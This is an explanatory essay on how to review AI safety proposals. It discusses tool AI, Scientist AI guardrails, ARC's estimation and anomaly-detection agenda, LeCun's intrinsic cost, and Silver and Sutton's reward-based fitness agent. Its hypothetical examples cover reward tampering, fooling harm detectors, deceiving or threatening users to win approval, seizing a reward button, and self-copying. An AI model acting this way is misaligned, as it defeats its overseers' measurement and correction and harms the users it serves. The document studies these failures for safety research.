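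Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action *A* would maximise a parameter *P*, given existing data *D*. An agent then carries out *A*, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely effects of *A* and the other actions that scored well. Karnofsky also distinguished tools from *oracles*, question-answering AIs that researchers usually imagined as dangerous agents locked in a box. A tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no goals of its own and so no reason to trick anybody.

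Karnofsky answered several objections in advance. A tool that needed more data could recommend collecting it instead of collecting it itself. Developers could use a tool to improve its own design for a set number of rounds and then stop. Programmers who wanted power enough to build agents anyway would probably ignore safety theory too. His proposal therefore ruled out some systems as tools, such as one that bought extra computing power without permission in order to answer a question better.

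In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky focused on the parts of Karnofsky's proposal that Karnofsky had described only in English. Karnofsky had sketched a program that turns the user's request into a scoring function, predicts the outcome of every possible action and reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky called four of its components "magical", meaning only that nobody had said how they would work: understanding what the user wants, modeling the world, finding a good plan without checking every possible one, and explaining the plan.

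The planning component could be weak or strong. Google Maps searches a known network of roads with standard methods. But computer scientists took about thirty years to develop an algorithm that solves any position of the Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. An AI that could develop such algorithms unaided would have to do original research and write its own code, so the comparison with Google Maps gives little reassurance about it.

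The explanation component matters more for safety. A program that prints its calculation has no occasion to deceive anyone, but the printout may be useless. A chess program's reason for a move is a search tree of billions of lines of play, and people can't check that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. A program that looks for a report the user will understand has to predict how the user will react to different reports, so the rule it uses to choose among them is important. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, accuracy isn't enough. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI reports that death is certain and near. The patient commits suicide in despair, which makes the report accurate and the cure free. A rule that favours good outcomes over accurate reports has a different fault, because it may select a false report that leads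 to a better outcome than a true one.

Karnofsky claimed that a tool has no reason to deceive, which fits a program that prints its calculation. He also claimed that it could be extraordinarily useful, which requires explanations that people can act on. He didn't switch between these two readings of "tool" under questioning, but he didn't specify in his proposal which one he meant. Yudkowsky admitted that no particular failure was certain.

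When Yudkowsky explained to designers how their AI would go wrong, most answered "Oh, but of course that's not what I meant." He therefore wanted to explain the failure to a neutral judge rather than to the inventor. The exception he gave was Marcus Hutter, who had defined an ideal reward-maximising agent, AIXI, in exact mathematics that left no room for reinterpretation. After some discussion, Hutter accepted that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button.

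Karnofsky had expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, since nearly all software seemed to work that way. Yudkowsky replied that people mostly notice the software that talks to them, and that a car doesn't ask permission before applying stability control. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues noted in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the leading AI companies were concentrating on agents. Anyone can also put back the step that Karnofsky left out. They pointed out that a model trained only to predict text has no goals in their sense, but that a surrounding program can put a goal into its input and use it as an agent.

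A participant in the 2012 debate had already asked, in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, how a tool ordered to reach a goal differs at the machine level from an agent programmed with the same goal. The answer depends on whether anything carries out the system's output and whether the system selects that output for its effect on people. Karnofsky covered the first question but left the second open.

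### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio has led the most detailed attempt to fill that gap. The "Scientist AI" that he and his colleagues proposed in 2025 outputs only probabilities. A user supplies a question or context *X* and a possible answer *Y*, and the system estimates the probability of *Y* given *X*. The patient in Yudkowsky's example would submit a statement such as "I will die of this disease within a year" and get back its probability, so the system would not write a report.

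A *world model* generates theories that might explain the data, and gives more weight to those that are short and fit well. An *inference machine* then estimates the weighted average of their predictions. If two theories have equal weight, and an action has a 90% chance of causing harm under one and a 10% chance under the other, the right answer is 50%. A model trained in the ordinary way might settle on either theory and output its prediction with too much confidence.

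Given the data and the starting assumptions, each query has one correct answer, so a perfectly trained system could not pick an answer for its effects. But when a prediction influences what it predicts, more than one answer could be correct. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if nobody publishes an alarming forecast. A published forecast of 90% would frighten away enough depositors to make itself correct, but a published forecast of 5% would also be correct. A system asked for an accurate public forecast could choose between them. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking about an imaginary world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence, where the only correct answer is 5%.

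Bengio and colleagues also define the dangerous agency they want to avoid, which they argue requires intelligence, *affordances* (ways of acting on the world) and *goal-directedness* (preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal). A classifier trained in the standard way to give accurate probabilities has no goal in this sense, but one that artificially gives double weight to one class does. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, limits the affordances and is supposed to have no goals. Bengio and colleagues admit that a trained network would only approximate the correct probabilities, and that nobody had yet shown how to scale up the methods for inferring theories. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and carrying out the answers.

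*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turned the absence of goals into a rule about training, called *consequence-invariance*. Training may depend only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions. The effects of using a prediction must not influence training or the choice of which trained model to keep. A reviewer can check for violations. RLHF breaks the rule because it rewards answers for their effect on evaluators. A company would also break it by training five versions and keeping the one that made customers happiest. Karnofsky's definition of a tool allowed both because it placed no restriction on training.

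The 2026 safety argument covers a predictor behind a guardrail. The guardrail compares the predictor's estimates of the probability of harm, *p*, if the system answers and if it stays silent. It blocks the answer if answering raises the log-odds of harm, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by more than a set threshold. If *p* is 0.1% with silence and 1% with an answer, the log-odds rise by about 2.3 (in natural logarithms), so a threshold of 2 would block the answer. A dangerous predictor could get past the guardrail only if it underestimated the probability of harm on many different queries, in a pattern that served the same harmful outcome. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are very rare among those that training could produce, and that nothing in consequence-invariant training pushes towards them. They prove that the chance of getting one is small if assumptions about this rarity and the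 training process hold.

To learn from human writing without adopting human opinions and aims, the system needs training data that separates "someone claimed that the drug is safe" from "the drug is safe". The paper gives requirements for a procedure that would sort the data this way, but the procedure itself is still missing.

A reviewer should also check that claims of usefulness and safety concern the same system. In its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio directs the research, presents Scientist AI as a monitor for other AI systems and as a way to speed up research. LawZero also acknowledges that the safety case does not by itself cover misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. A monitor that estimates whether another AI's action would cause harm is close to the system in the theorem,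 but an automated researcher that plans experiments and uses tools is not. Anyone who cites the theorem to defend the automated researcher has changed the reading.

### The Matching Sampling Principle

The agenda of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, combines a fairly definite claim with a hope that nobody has yet made definite. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) is one ARC researcher's personal account of the plan. Researchers would monitor a model's training, record structure as it forms, use that record to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate was acceptably small.

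The usual way to make such an estimate is sampling, which means running the model on many random inputs and counting how often the event occurs. This works badly for rare events. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Its probability is 10^−18, so sampling would need about 10^18 runs to detect it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

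The Matching Sampling Principle is the claim that for every network design, some "mechanistic" method can estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling does. The method may use an explanation of the network's structure if the explanation is not much longer than the list of the network's parameters. In the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, the method must achieve a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is the error sampling would have. With ε = 0.01, for example, the method must match the accuracy of 10,000 samples.

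An earlier version was too easy to satisfy because the explanation could simply state the answer. Neyman and colleagues therefore gave the network an additional input, *c*, and required the method to do well on average over random values of *c*. A short explanation can't list the answers for all those values, so the change meets Popper's condition by ruling out explanations that only state the answers.

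ARC's researcher illustrates "mechanistic" with a problem from number theory. Let λ(*i*) be +1 if *i* has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeats. For example, λ(6) = +1 because 6 = 2 × 3, and λ(8) = −1 because 8 = 2 × 2 × 2. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the numbers from 1 to *N* = 2^30, about 1.07 billion. Suppose someone computes 1,000 of the values and gets +1 for 520 of them and −1 for 480, for a sum of 40. Sampling estimates the average as 40/1,000 = 0.04, while the mechanistic estimator divides the same sum by *N*, which gives 40/2^30, or about 3.7 × 10^−8.

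Both numbers come from the formula

estimate = [40 + (*N* − 1,000) × *μ*] / *N*,

where *μ* is the average that the estimator assumes for all the values nobody has computed. Sampling sets *μ* to 0.04 on the assumption that those values resemble the computed ones. The mechanistic estimator sets *μ* to 0 because it starts from an argument that +1 and −1 are equally common, and that knowing one value tells us nothing about another. The 1,000 computed values then count only for themselves, and they are a tiny part of the total.

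In this case the mechanistic estimate is probably much better. If the signs behave like coin flips, the true average will typically lie about 1/√*N* ≈ 0.00003 from zero, so an estimate close to zero will be off by about that much. The average of 1,000 coin flips is typically off by 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.03, about a thousand times more. ARC's researcher noted that the independence of the signs was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has since proved the hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certifies the result. Strictly, the hypothesis implies that the sum of the signs grows hardly faster than √*N*, which is the fact that matters here.

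The same method can fail badly. If the true average were 0.04, the mechanistic estimate would be wrong by almost exactly 0.04, and computing another 1,000 values would barely change the estimate. Correcting the error would require an explanation of why +1 is more common. Neyman and colleagues accept this consequence. In their view, an estimator with only a rough argument that the average is zero should still give a number close to zero, even if the network outputs 1 on all of a hundred tested inputs.

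To refute the principle, someone would have to find a network design for which every mechanistic method does worse than sampling at some level of accuracy, whatever short explanation it receives. One method's failure is not enough, because another might succeed. Neyman and colleagues can also blame a failure on an incomplete explanation, since they hold that a method with a full explanation would do no worse than sampling.

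ARC also has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The word has to exclude sampling, or the principle is trivially true, because sampling matches its own speed and accuracy. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of notes, describes "mechanistic" as "feels pretty different from sampling". ARC's stricter working rule is that a mechanistic method must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour, in the whole network or any part of it. The rule clearly separates the two estimators of λ. But if a mathematician proved that no method obeying it could match sampling, ARC might still say it had meant something slightly different.

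Narrower versions of the claim are easier to test. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network, with random weights. In networks 256 units wide, their best methods outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate versions began to do worse than sampling. This doesn't refute the principle, because they also proved, for a class of such networks, that their method beats sampling at any fixed depth once the network is wide enough. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling in very deep networks, or in narrow ones at very high accuracy, and a proof that none can would refute the principle.

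In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu offer outsiders at least $100,000 in prizes for improving on ARC's methods for random MLPs. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* adds test cases from outside neural networks, such as estimating how many solutions a random logic problem has.

When an event is rare, a small error can be meaningless. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* gives the example of a combination lock. Anyone who guesses that a random combination has no chance of opening it is almost exactly right without having learned anything about the lock. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring error relative to the true probability. Their method had a relative error below 30% for events with a probability of roughly one in 570,000, using about as much computation as 5,700 samples.

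These successes are on random networks, but a safety plan needs them on trained ones. ARC's researcher admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding the structure in a network and turning it into a usable explanation. The researcher says good toy examples would be a big win and continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag", so a reviewer knows which result should lower confidence in the plan.

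### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Even a perfect estimator would be of limited use if the model could fool the detector that classifies outcomes as catastrophic, for example by tampering with the cameras it relies on. ARC posed a version of this problem in its ELK contest and hopes to solve it with *mechanistic anomaly detection*. If researchers understood why a model's behaviour normally looks good, they might be able to notice when it looks good for the wrong reason.

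Neyman and colleagues sketch how developers would use this in training. For an input *x*, let *C*(*x*) be 1 if the detector reports a catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't. Let *A*(*x*) be 1 if the detector reports no catastrophe but for an unusual reason. Developers would then train the model to minimise the average of

max{*C*(*x*), *A*(*x*)},

so that fooling the detector would cost the model as much as causing a catastrophe openly. Everything depends on *A*, and nobody has defined "an unusual reason".

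On a broad reading, *A* flags every input on which the model's internal workings differ from those in training. It might catch the tampering, but it would also flag harmless questions of a new kind. If *A* instead flags only the differences that matter, somebody has to specify which ones matter, which is the problem *A* was supposed to solve. A defender could rely on the broad reading when asked whether the method would miss anything, and on the narrow one when asked about false alarms.

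ARC's researcher doesn't attempt such a defence, and concedes in the post that nobody has turned the idea into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone found serious evidence for it. The researcher also admits they can't begin to explain how the method would work. Some colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold. The researcher expects that anomaly detection would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked, but a reviewer should treat it as a research aim and give it no weight in an argument that a system is safe.

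The 2026 post lists anomaly detection as optional, but the 2025 version relied on it to handle a model clever enough to fool the detector. Without anomaly detection, ARC needs a detector that the model can't fool, or some other precise measure of good and bad behaviour to train against. ARC's researcher thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is choosing what to align AI to.

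## Tracing the steps from design to safe behaviour

Once the reviewer has settled on one reading of the proposal, they can draw it as a chain of boxes joined by arrows. The first box holds something the builders do, such as writing a reward function, and the last holds the promised behaviour. The reviewer labels each arrow with a verb describing how one box leads to the next. If the only verb anyone can supply is a version of the safety word, such as "aligns", the reviewer marks the step as unfilled.

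Suppose a team wants a care-home robot that doesn't leave residents in distress. Nurses will label recordings of residents, a network will learn from the labels to recognise distress, and the robot's "compassion layer" will ensure that it responds well. The chain is

nurses label recordings → network recognises distress → compassion layer ensures a response → robot helps.

An engineer could start on the labelling and the network today, but the third step is missing because "ensures" doesn't describe a process. The team could have supplied that step by writing that the robot calls a nurse whenever the network's distress score passes 0.8. The design might still be poor, because the network could miss residents who suffer quietly, but a critic would have a specific mechanism to criticise.

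### Missing arrows and filler terms

Biologists often draw chains like this, and philosophers have studied how they do it. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Entities are things, such as a neurotransmitter and a receptor, and activities are what they do, such as binding. In a diagram A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities. If nobody can specify the activity behind an arrow, the explanation has a gap, however much we know about A, B and C. Safety proposals often have such gaps. They list a critic, a monitor and a value model, with little about how any of them affects the others.

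Machamer and colleagues call a description with such gaps a *sketch*. A *schema* also omits detail, but people know how to fill it in. "DNA → RNA → protein" is a schema because a biologist can explain the chemistry behind each arrow. "We will use RLHF" is also a schema because engineers can look up the procedure. So a proposal isn't flawed just because it is brief.

Their main example is the search for how cells make proteins, which are chains of amino acids in a definite order. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that showed where the energy came from and where in the cell the assembly happened, but it had no step that put the amino acids in order. In 1954 the molecular biologist James Watson drew a diagram that included this step. He proposed that RNA had holes of different shapes, that each amino acid fell into a hole that fitted it, and that neighbouring amino acids then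 bonded. Each step specified an activity, but the proposal was wrong. Different species make different proteins, so their RNA should have had different holes, but the RNA at the assembly sites was very similar across species. Biologists later found that another molecule, messenger RNA, carries the order, and that small transfer RNAs bring the amino acids and pair with the messenger RNA through hydrogen bonds.

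A good reviewer would have asked Zamecnik what orders the amino acids and Watson whether the RNA varies enough between species. Zamecnik recalled in 1999 that his group had known they needed a role for DNA. Acknowledging a gap like that is useful because researchers then know what to look for, in this case an activity that could order amino acids.

Gaps do more harm when a word hides them. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, observes that some models leave crucial details "hidden behind filler terms". In biology, these terms include "activate", "encode" and "process". In safety proposals, the reviewer should look for "ensure", "instil", "ground" and "internalise". Craver also distinguishes a conjecture about how something could work from an account of how it actually works. Watson's holes were a conjecture, and so is any safety proposal for a system nobody has built. Filling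 in all the arrows makes such a proposal testable, but it still has to be tested.

The reviewer also has to decide how much detail is enough, since every step contains smaller ones. Molecular biologists usually stop at chemical bonds and leave quantum mechanics to physicists. Machamer and colleagues call this *bottoming out*, and note that the stopping point depends on the field. In machine learning, an explanation can reasonably stop at "training makes highly rewarded answers more likely", because developers do this every day. If it stops at "the model internalises the rule", it still has to explain how, because nobody can reliably make that happen.

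### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

A chain with no missing arrows can still break if it relies on something in the world that turns out to be false. Software engineers have a way to bring such assumptions into the open. In "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson distinguished the *requirement* R, which describes what people want to be true in the world, from the *specification* S, which describes what the machine must do. They connected the two with *domain assumptions* K, facts about how the world behaves. Engineers have to show that

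S, K ⊢ R,

which means that R follows logically from S and K together.

Teachers of the subject often use a simplified account of a plane crash in Warsaw in 1993. Reverse thrust slows a plane after landing but is extremely dangerous in flight, so R is that pilots can use it exactly when the plane is moving along the runway. The software can't detect a runway and relies on sensors in the wheels, so S is to enable reverse thrust exactly when the sensors indicate that the wheels are turning. K is that the sensors indicate this exactly when the plane is moving along the runway. Together, S and K imply R. But the runway was wet that day, the wheels skimmed over the water without turning properly, and the software blocked reverse thrust when the pilots needed it. The plane overran the runway and two people died. In this account, the software met its specification, and the engineers' mistake was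 in K.

Suppose R is "the model never deceives its users" and a team proposes the specification S, "the model shall communicate non-deceptively". R follows from S without any assumptions K, so a restated goal passes the logical test. But it fails Zave and Jackson's further condition that a machine must be able to carry out the specification. S may constrain only actions the machine controls and rely only on information the machine receives, and it may not depend on future events. "Enable reverse thrust when the wheel sensors report turning" meets these conditions, while "enable reverse thrust when the plane is on the runway" does not. A reviewer should be suspicious of a proposal with no assumptions, because nearly every real mechanism depends on some fact about the world.

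Emmanuel Letier and Axel van Lamsweerde developed this condition into a check on each component in "Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration" (2002). The engineer assigns a goal to one component, which may be a person, a device or a program, and asks whether it can monitor the quantities it needs to know and control the ones it has to change. The care-home robot fails this check for the goal "keep residents free of distress". It receives sound and images and controls its arms and a call button, but it can't observe distress directly or control anyone's mood.

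The usual remedy is to split the goal. The people who train the network must make its score track distress, the robot must call a nurse when the score passes 0.8, and the nurse must arrive within five minutes. A manager could check each requirement separately and find out which one had failed. Letier and van Lamsweerde also count a goal as unrealisable if it has no time limit. For example, an AI could delay for ever without violating the goal that it will "eventually benefit everyone".

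Training can reward a machine-learning system for making a measurement inaccurate, a problem the plane's reverse-thrust software did not have. A robot that developers reward for low distress scores could lower them by turning its microphone away from the residents. Even if a low score meant a calm resident in every recording the nurses labelled, it would no longer mean that once the robot did this. The reviewer should also ask whether a component can change a measurement without changing the thing it measures.

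### Training stories

Developers of a learning system write the training process, and the finished program's behaviour results from it. They therefore need to argue why that process would lead to a particular behaviour. Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a format for this argument, called a *training story*, in "How Do We Become Confident in the Safety of a Machine Learning System?" (2021). Its *training goal* describes the model the developers hope to get, including roughly how it would work inside and why it would be good to have. Its *training rationale* explains why the training process would produce that model.

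Suppose the care-home developers reward their robot each time it calls a nurse and the nurse confirms the resident was in distress. The training goal is a model that looks for signs of distress and reports them. Other models could earn the same reward. One might learn which rooms house the most unhappy residents and call nurses there at random. Another might upset residents and then report it. The rationale has to explain why training would lead to the intended model rather than one of these.

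Hubinger divides the rationale into *constraints*, which are properties the finished model must have because of how developers trained it, and *nudges*, which make one of the remaining models more likely than the others. Moving residents between rooms during training would add a constraint, because a model that relied on room numbers would lose reward. If training favours simple models, that would be a nudge. It might help here if looking for distress is simpler than causing it, but the developers would need evidence. Many proposals have no rationale beyond "we reward the behaviour, so the model will want to do it", which doesn't explain why training would produce that model rather than another that gets the same reward.

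### LeCun's intrinsic cost

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) presents a plan for machines that learn and reason more like animals, and explains step by step how such a machine would choose what to do. The machine first perceives the state of the world. An *actor* module then proposes a sequence of actions, a *world model* predicts the states that would follow, and a *cost module* scores those states. The actor revises the sequence until the predicted cost is low, carries out the first action, and starts again.

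The cost has two parts,

*C*(*s*) = *IC*(*s*) + *TC*(*s*).

The *trainable critic*, *TC*, learns to predict future costs. The *intrinsic cost*, *IC*, plays the part of pain and hunger, and is a weighted sum of basic drives:

*IC*(*s*) = *u*₁*IC*₁(*s*) + … + *u*ₖ*IC*ₖ(*s*).

LeCun wants these drives fixed in advance, and he wants neither learning nor outsiders to be able to alter them. He says this prevents "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

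Some drives are easy to write. To make a robot keep its battery charged, an engineer could set the cost at 1 minus the charge, so that a battery at 90% costs 0.1. LeCun also suggests social drives. The robot might seek human company, enjoy praise and find people's pain unpleasant. It might also feel good "when perceiving joy in nearby humans", as a source of empathy. The chain for pain is

person is in pain → perception module represents the scene → pain cost rises → critic learns to predict the rise → actor avoids plans that lead to it.

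LeCun explains at length how a critic learns and how an actor plans, but he gives neither a formula for the pain cost nor a way to train it. Byrnes has argued since 2023 that this part of the design is missing, and LeCun's text supports his claim. The omission matters because, as LeCun writes, the design of the intrinsic cost determines the nature of the agent's behaviour.

LeCun acknowledges other gaps. He doesn't know whether the world model can learn what it needs from video, and he calls the *configurator*, a module that prepares the other modules for each task, the most mysterious part of the proposal. But he doesn't include the social drives in his list of what is missing.

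The configurator also affects the drives, because it sets the weights *u*. LeCun warns that complicated adjustments could make the basic drives, including any safety guardrails, hard to control, and he prefers to let the configurator change only the weights. But changing the weights is enough to cause harm. Suppose plan A finishes a job quickly but hurts someone, with a task cost of 0 and a pain cost of 5. Plan B is slower and hurts nobody, with a task cost of 2 and a pain cost of 0. With both weights at 1, the total cost is 5 for A and 2 for B, so the robot chooses B. If the configurator lowers the weight on pain to 0.3, A's total cost falls to 1.5 and the robot chooses A. The pain function is the same in both cases, so making it immutable doesn't prevent the harm.

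Existing methods might fill the gap in the pain cost. LeCun mentions that an agent could watch expert teachers and infer their objective, but he would put the result in the trainable critic, so it would not be a fixed drive. In Byrnes's attempt to complete the design, people would score examples for kindness or sociability, a network would learn to predict the scores, and engineers would build that network into the intrinsic cost. This is close to Hibbard's first proposal and has a similar weakness. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (Roman Leventov, 2023) quotes Byrnes's example of an AI that enjoys films of happy people, begins to make its own, and discovers that odd visual textures raise its score far higher than any real person could.

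Leventov's reply to Byrnes proposes an "Altruism Controller", a module that would keep statistics on how much a robot's social drives contribute to its decisions compared with drives such as saving power or gaining resources. Saving power normally dominates when the robot plans an arm movement, but people's happiness normally should when it plans a whole day. If self-interested drives influenced a day's plan unusually strongly, the controller would make the robot reconsider at a higher level or reset the actor.

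A controller of this kind would help with the weights, because it could notice that the robot had chosen plan A after concern for pain had lost almost all its weight. But it has to take the output of the social drives as given. A robot absorbed in its own films of happy people would appear to be acting from very strong social motives, so the controller would leave it alone. Leventov concedes that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it.

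Leventov would also add modules to the critic that judge whether a plan conforms to ethics, physics, game theory and other disciplines as humans practise them. He recognises that humans disagree about these disciplines. Byrnes replied that he would still have "no idea what code to write" even if only one person's opinion counted. Leventov responded with another post, on training the agent with the outputs of an "exemplary actor" based on a language model. That gives engineers a source of data, but they would still need to explain why the exemplary actor behaves well and why the agent would adopt its aims as well as copying its actions.

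LeCun's design does allow safety rules that engineers could write. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists violations of "hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the intrinsic costs. For example, given a reliable way to detect people, an engineer could forbid a robot arm to move faster than 25 centimetres a second when a person is within a metre. In August 2025, LeCun responded to Hinton's talk of maternal instincts by again recommending built-in guardrails. He named submission to humans and empathy as the most important, and added simpler ones, such as not running people over. The simpler ones can be defined by distances and speeds, but he still hasn't given a function for empathy.

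LeCun's proposal is a sketch, in the sense used by Machamer and colleagues. He presents it as a position paper and expects the work to take many years, so the gap doesn't justify abandoning the research. But the architecture so far gives no reason to expect a machine built on it to be kind.

### Silver and Sutton's fitness agent

Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* does state what the machine should do, which is to earn reward from signals such as the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. Developers usually reward an answer when an expert approves of it, before anyone has tried it. Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure what happens afterwards. For example, someone who has eaten a cake is a better judge of it than an expert who has read the recipe. Measuring results has an advantage over rewarding answers that raters believe, since a convincing but useless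 exercise plan won't lower anyone's resting heart rate.

Zave and Jackson's test gives:

- R: the user becomes fitter.
- S: the agent takes the available action that most increases a score based on heart rate, sleep and steps.
- K: the available action that most increases the score also makes the user fitter.

R follows from S and K, and S mentions only readings the agent receives and actions it controls. That makes S a proper specification, so the reviewer can turn to K.

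Whether K is true depends on which actions are available. For simplicity, we can ignore heart rate and define the score as daily steps divided by 10,000 plus hours of sleep divided by 8. A user who walks 4,000 steps and sleeps six hours scores 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15. Good coaching raises this to 8,000 steps and seven hours, which scores 0.8 + 0.875 = 1.675. An app that can only send messages can do little except coach, so K is roughly true for it. A robot that can take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker, as in Byrnes's example, might record 100,000 steps and score 10.75 while the user stays on the sofa. The developers could stop counting at 10,000 steps, but the shaken tracker would still score 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, which is higher than the score from coaching.

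Evidence that the assumption holds for one agent is weak evidence that it holds for an agent that can take all the same actions and others, because a single new action with a high score and a bad effect is enough to make it false. Years of success with fitness apps would therefore not support using the same reward in the much more capable agents that Silver and Sutton expect.

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes considers limiting the set of actions by rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. This would remove most of the motive for elaborate schemes, but also the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive. He notes that some of Silver's colleagues at Google DeepMind have studied MONA, a training method that discourages effective strategies that people can't understand. Silver and Sutton, however, hope that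 agents will find such strategies.

The proposal relies on user feedback to correct bad rewards. This feedback drives an upper level of learning that adjusts the mixture of signals. Byrnes, who says he may have misunderstood a brief description, pictures a user pressing a "good" or "bad" button to tune a hundred weights on quantities such as body mass index and company profits. He calls this a "100-dimensional snake pit" because he thinks every mixture is dangerous.

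A short calculation shows when he is right. Count each signal so that higher is better. Let *h*ᵢ be the reading of signal *i* after honest coaching and *t*ᵢ its reading after tampering. If tampering does at least as well on every signal, so that *t*ᵢ ≥ *h*ᵢ for each *i*, then

Σ *w*ᵢ*t*ᵢ ≥ Σ *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ

for any weights *w*ᵢ that are not negative. The upper level can then adjust the weights for ever without making coaching the better choice. To escape, it needs a signal that tampering makes worse. Reported satisfaction could be one, because people object when a robot takes their tracker, and a large enough weight on it would make coaching win. That works until the agent can raise the reports as well, by threatening or deceiving the user. Silver and Sutton would let a neural network combine the signals, and it could use more complicated rules than weighted sums. It might disregard implausible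 step counts, for instance, and the agent would have to fake plausible ones.

Silver and Sutton add that one can also see the user's feedback as the agent's single overall objective and the measured signals as a means of achieving it. On that view, Byrnes's objection about forced feedback applies directly.

Silver and Sutton write that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", but that people can often correct a misaligned reward "by trial and error", as managers change an employee's targets when they see the employee gaming them. If an agent began to make too many paperclips, they expect that signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They also expect the agent to recognise when it is causing distress and adapt.

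A step is missing between recognising distress and wanting to prevent it. Byrnes gives the example of a man called Ahmed, who queues for ice cream and gets it. An observer learns what Ahmed wants and how queues work, but gains a reason to join the queue only if they already like ice cream. Similarly, an agent could understand a user's distress perfectly and treat it only as a fact to plan around. For the agent to want to prevent distress, distress would have to lower its reward, which again gives the agent a reason to manipulate how distress is measured.

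Some commenters on Byrnes's post were less pessimistic. One thought that human feedback would handle cases like the paint shaker, because AI researchers could reasonably expect the agent to be too weak to force anyone's approval while its values were forming, and any attempt would earn disapproval. Byrnes compared this to predicting that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, would learn early on that losing its queen is bad and so never discover a queen sacrifice. He argued that a learner powerful enough to run a company would keep exploring and find strategies that failed when it was weaker.

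The same commenter thought Byrnes had focused too much on faulty rewards. An agent might instead learn to pursue an odd stand-in that matches the reward in familiar situations but differs from it in new ones. This disagreement concerns the training rationale, and Silver and Sutton leave it open because they don't describe what the trained agent would be trying to do. Byrnes agrees that an agent's learned aims can differ from its reward, as when people avoid an addictive drug because they foresee getting hooked. He expects continued learning to correct most such differences, since an agent that acts on a mistaken estimate soon gets a disappointing reward. But the correction comes too late if the action was irreversible, such as copying itself to other computers or rewriting its reward function.

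Another exchange was about whether developers could build such capable agents without first solving the problem. A commenter argued that agents which game their rewards would produce papers and code that look good but don't work, so bad rewards would hold back capabilities as well as safety. Byrnes answered by proposing a reward button. The owner asks the AI to earn a billion dollars and presses the button only after checking that the money is in the bank. This would give the AI a strong reason to do real work, and would make its owner rich, until the AI became able to seize the button. If he is right, a reviewer could learn very little about K from the commercial success of these agents.

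One commenter suggested that a defender of Silver might reply that the sketch is incomplete, but that researchers will be able to keep improving it before any AI can do irreparable damage. This reply adds an assumption about timing to K. Byrnes objected that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution until someone finds one. Another commenter expected patches to work in every case developers test and then fail at some higher level of ability, and thought that this level matters most. If patches fail early, companies will have to invest in alignment. The dangerous case is one in which patches keep working until AI can automate AI research, but fail before it can automate alignment research. Silver and Sutton would need to say how capable an agent can become before K stops being true, and how its developers would find out in time.

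## Searching for a case in which the proposal fails

A proposal can describe every step and still lead to a dangerous system. To check for this, the reviewer looks for a *counterexample*, a concrete, consistent description of a situation in which the developers follow the proposal and the system is still unsafe.

In a 2022 contest about an AI that guards a diamond, one participant suggested attaching to the diamond a chip that constantly sends a signal nothing else could fake. Someone replied that a thief could detach the chip and leave it in the vault or, if it was too firmly attached, cut off that piece of the diamond and steal the rest. The participant then suggested covering the diamond with chips fragile enough to break under a diamond cutter. Within a few messages, a general idea about better sensors had become a more specific design, and both people knew which attack it had to withstand.

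### Christiano's method

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes using such exchanges to do research. He wants to prevent what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He proposes a training algorithm, tells a story in which it produces such an AI, and adds detail until the story either holds together or contradicts itself. If it holds together, he changes the algorithm. The story doesn't have to be likely. When Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how compelling it had to be, Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until proven implausible.

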